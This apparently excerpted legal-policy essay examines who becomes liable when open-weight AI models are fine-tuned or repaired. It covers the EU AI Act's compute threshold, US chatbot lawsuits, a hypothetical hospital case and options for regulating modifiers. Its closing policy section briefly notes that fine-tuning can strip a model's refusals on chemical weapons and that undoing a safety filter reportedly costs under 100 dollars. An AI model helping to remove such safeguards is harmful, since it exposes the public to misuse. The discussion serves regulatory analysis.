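Someone who changes a general-purpose model may become its *provider*, the AI Act's term for the person responsible for putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, this threshold is a sign of significant change, not an absolute rule.

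A repairer who neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it instead applies a limit of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The housing charity's fine-tuning took about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the lower limit is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 775,000 times as much.

Retraining a large model from scratch on corrected data would exceed the limit, so the repair that the free software movement most wants users to be able to make is also the one most likely to bring regulatory duties. Someone who changes another developer's model has these duties only for the change. They must document it, describe the new training data, and follow copyright rules for that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce the risks of the changed model.

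### Lawsuits and statutes in the United States

American claimants have mostly sued companies that run their own chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the company's companion chatbot for her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling on whether the app was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used GPT-4o, brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025.

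Neither case involves a developer whose weights someone else downloaded and modified. American courts traditionally ask whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can argue in its defence that someone else later modified the product, especially if it couldn't have foreseen this. A developer who publishes weights for people to modify can hardly claim that modification was unforeseeable, but it may not have been able to foresee the particular change that caused the harm.

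California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Someone who repaired a model badly therefore cannot use this defence, but they are not automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the injury.

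### A hospital repairs a model and harms a patient

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses an open-weight language model, which a company released under the MIT licence, to summarise blood tests for its doctors. The model misreads blood-sugar results from one laboratory because the laboratory reports them in different units, so the hospital fine-tunes it on 2,000 corrected reports. The errors stop, but the repaired model sometimes leaves out a warning about poor kidney function that the original always included. A doctor relies on one of these summaries and prescribes a normal dose of a drug, and the patient suffers kidney damage.

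The patient could consider several defendants:

| Possible defendant | Possible basis for the claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | It manufactured the model and supplied it commercially | The fault probably arose after release |
| The hospital | It substantially modified the model, or tested it carelessly | The change wasn't substantial, or the tests were reasonable |
| A contractor who did the fine-tuning | It supplied a defective version or worked carelessly | The hospital's design or instructions caused the fault |
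| The doctor | Relying on the summary was careless | A competent doctor would have done the same |

The hospital probably faces the greatest risk of liability. Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard or change its nature. The lost kidney warning is a new hazard, so the dispute would mostly be about what the developer had foreseen. A public hospital could also argue that treating patients isn't a commercial activity, in which case it may not have legally put the model into service.

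People who modify products have a defence if the fault is in a part that the modification didn't affect. A programmer who had corrected only a unit-conversion function could use this defence fairly easily. Fine-tuning can change answers on subjects that weren't in the training examples, so the hospital would struggle to prove that its work had nothing to do with the missing warning. If the original model had also omitted the warning, saved test results from before the repair could be the hospital's best evidence.

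The patient's lawyers might try to hold the developer responsible for the hospital's change as well. Under the Directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the MIT licence permits every modification. A court might well reject this argument, since the developer didn't know about the change and couldn't have supervised it. But the Directive's wording could support it, and a developer who lost the case would have a strong reason to stop allowing modifications.

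The AI Act could add further duties. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says that medical devices remain under the Act's full rules for *high-risk* systems. Those rules start to apply to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. If the summarising software is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the hospital may be the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. The amended Act also requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to agree in writing with such a provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the supplier, but it is hard to see how a hospital that only downloaded the model would get this agreement.

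Making the repair therefore probably increases the hospital's exposure to claims that don't require proof of carelessness. But if staff had kept using the unrepaired model knowing that it misread blood-sugar results, a patient harmed by that error would have had a strong negligence claim. The hospital could have reduced both risks by suspending the model, or by paying a medical software company to repair it and take on the manufacturer's responsibility. A hospital that makes its own repair should test for every warning the old model gave, not only the error it meant to fix.

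Most courts in the United States treat hospitals as providing a service, not selling a product, so a case against the hospital would usually depend on whether it had repaired, tested and used the model with reasonable care.

### Whether to regulate people who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies for the EU and the United Kingdom. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to limit the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law.

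The main argument for regulating people who modify models is that rules covering only the original developers leave a large gap. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and somebody else may train it to answer them. The original developer can't predict every change, but the person making a change at least knows what it is for. Even an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can make the model more useful to criminals.

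On the other hand, there are a great many modifiers around the world, from individuals to large companies. Many lack the information about the original model needed to assess its risks. A testing requirement that a large company could easily meet could make the housing charity give up its repair. Regulators would also struggle to find people who upload models anonymously, who are probably more dangerous on average than a charity that regulators can easily find.

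Regulating the original developers is easier because there are fewer of them and they have more money. But they may respond by restricting modifications more than necessary, or by not releasing weights at all, and then nobody else could repair their models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, suggests that developers of commercial models could limit what customers may change, or make them pay any fines that their changes cause. It warns that adding such terms to an open-source release could be risky, because the AI Act's relief depends on a licence that lets people modify the model freely.

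Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and some duties for original developers. They would regulate modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is more sensible than a general duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model, but it needs a good test for choosing whom to regulate, and computing power is a poor one. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing a safety filter costs less than 100 dollars, so some of the most worrying changes would probably fall far below the Commission's one-third limit, while a university that retrained a model to remove private records could exceed it. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the limit and says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.
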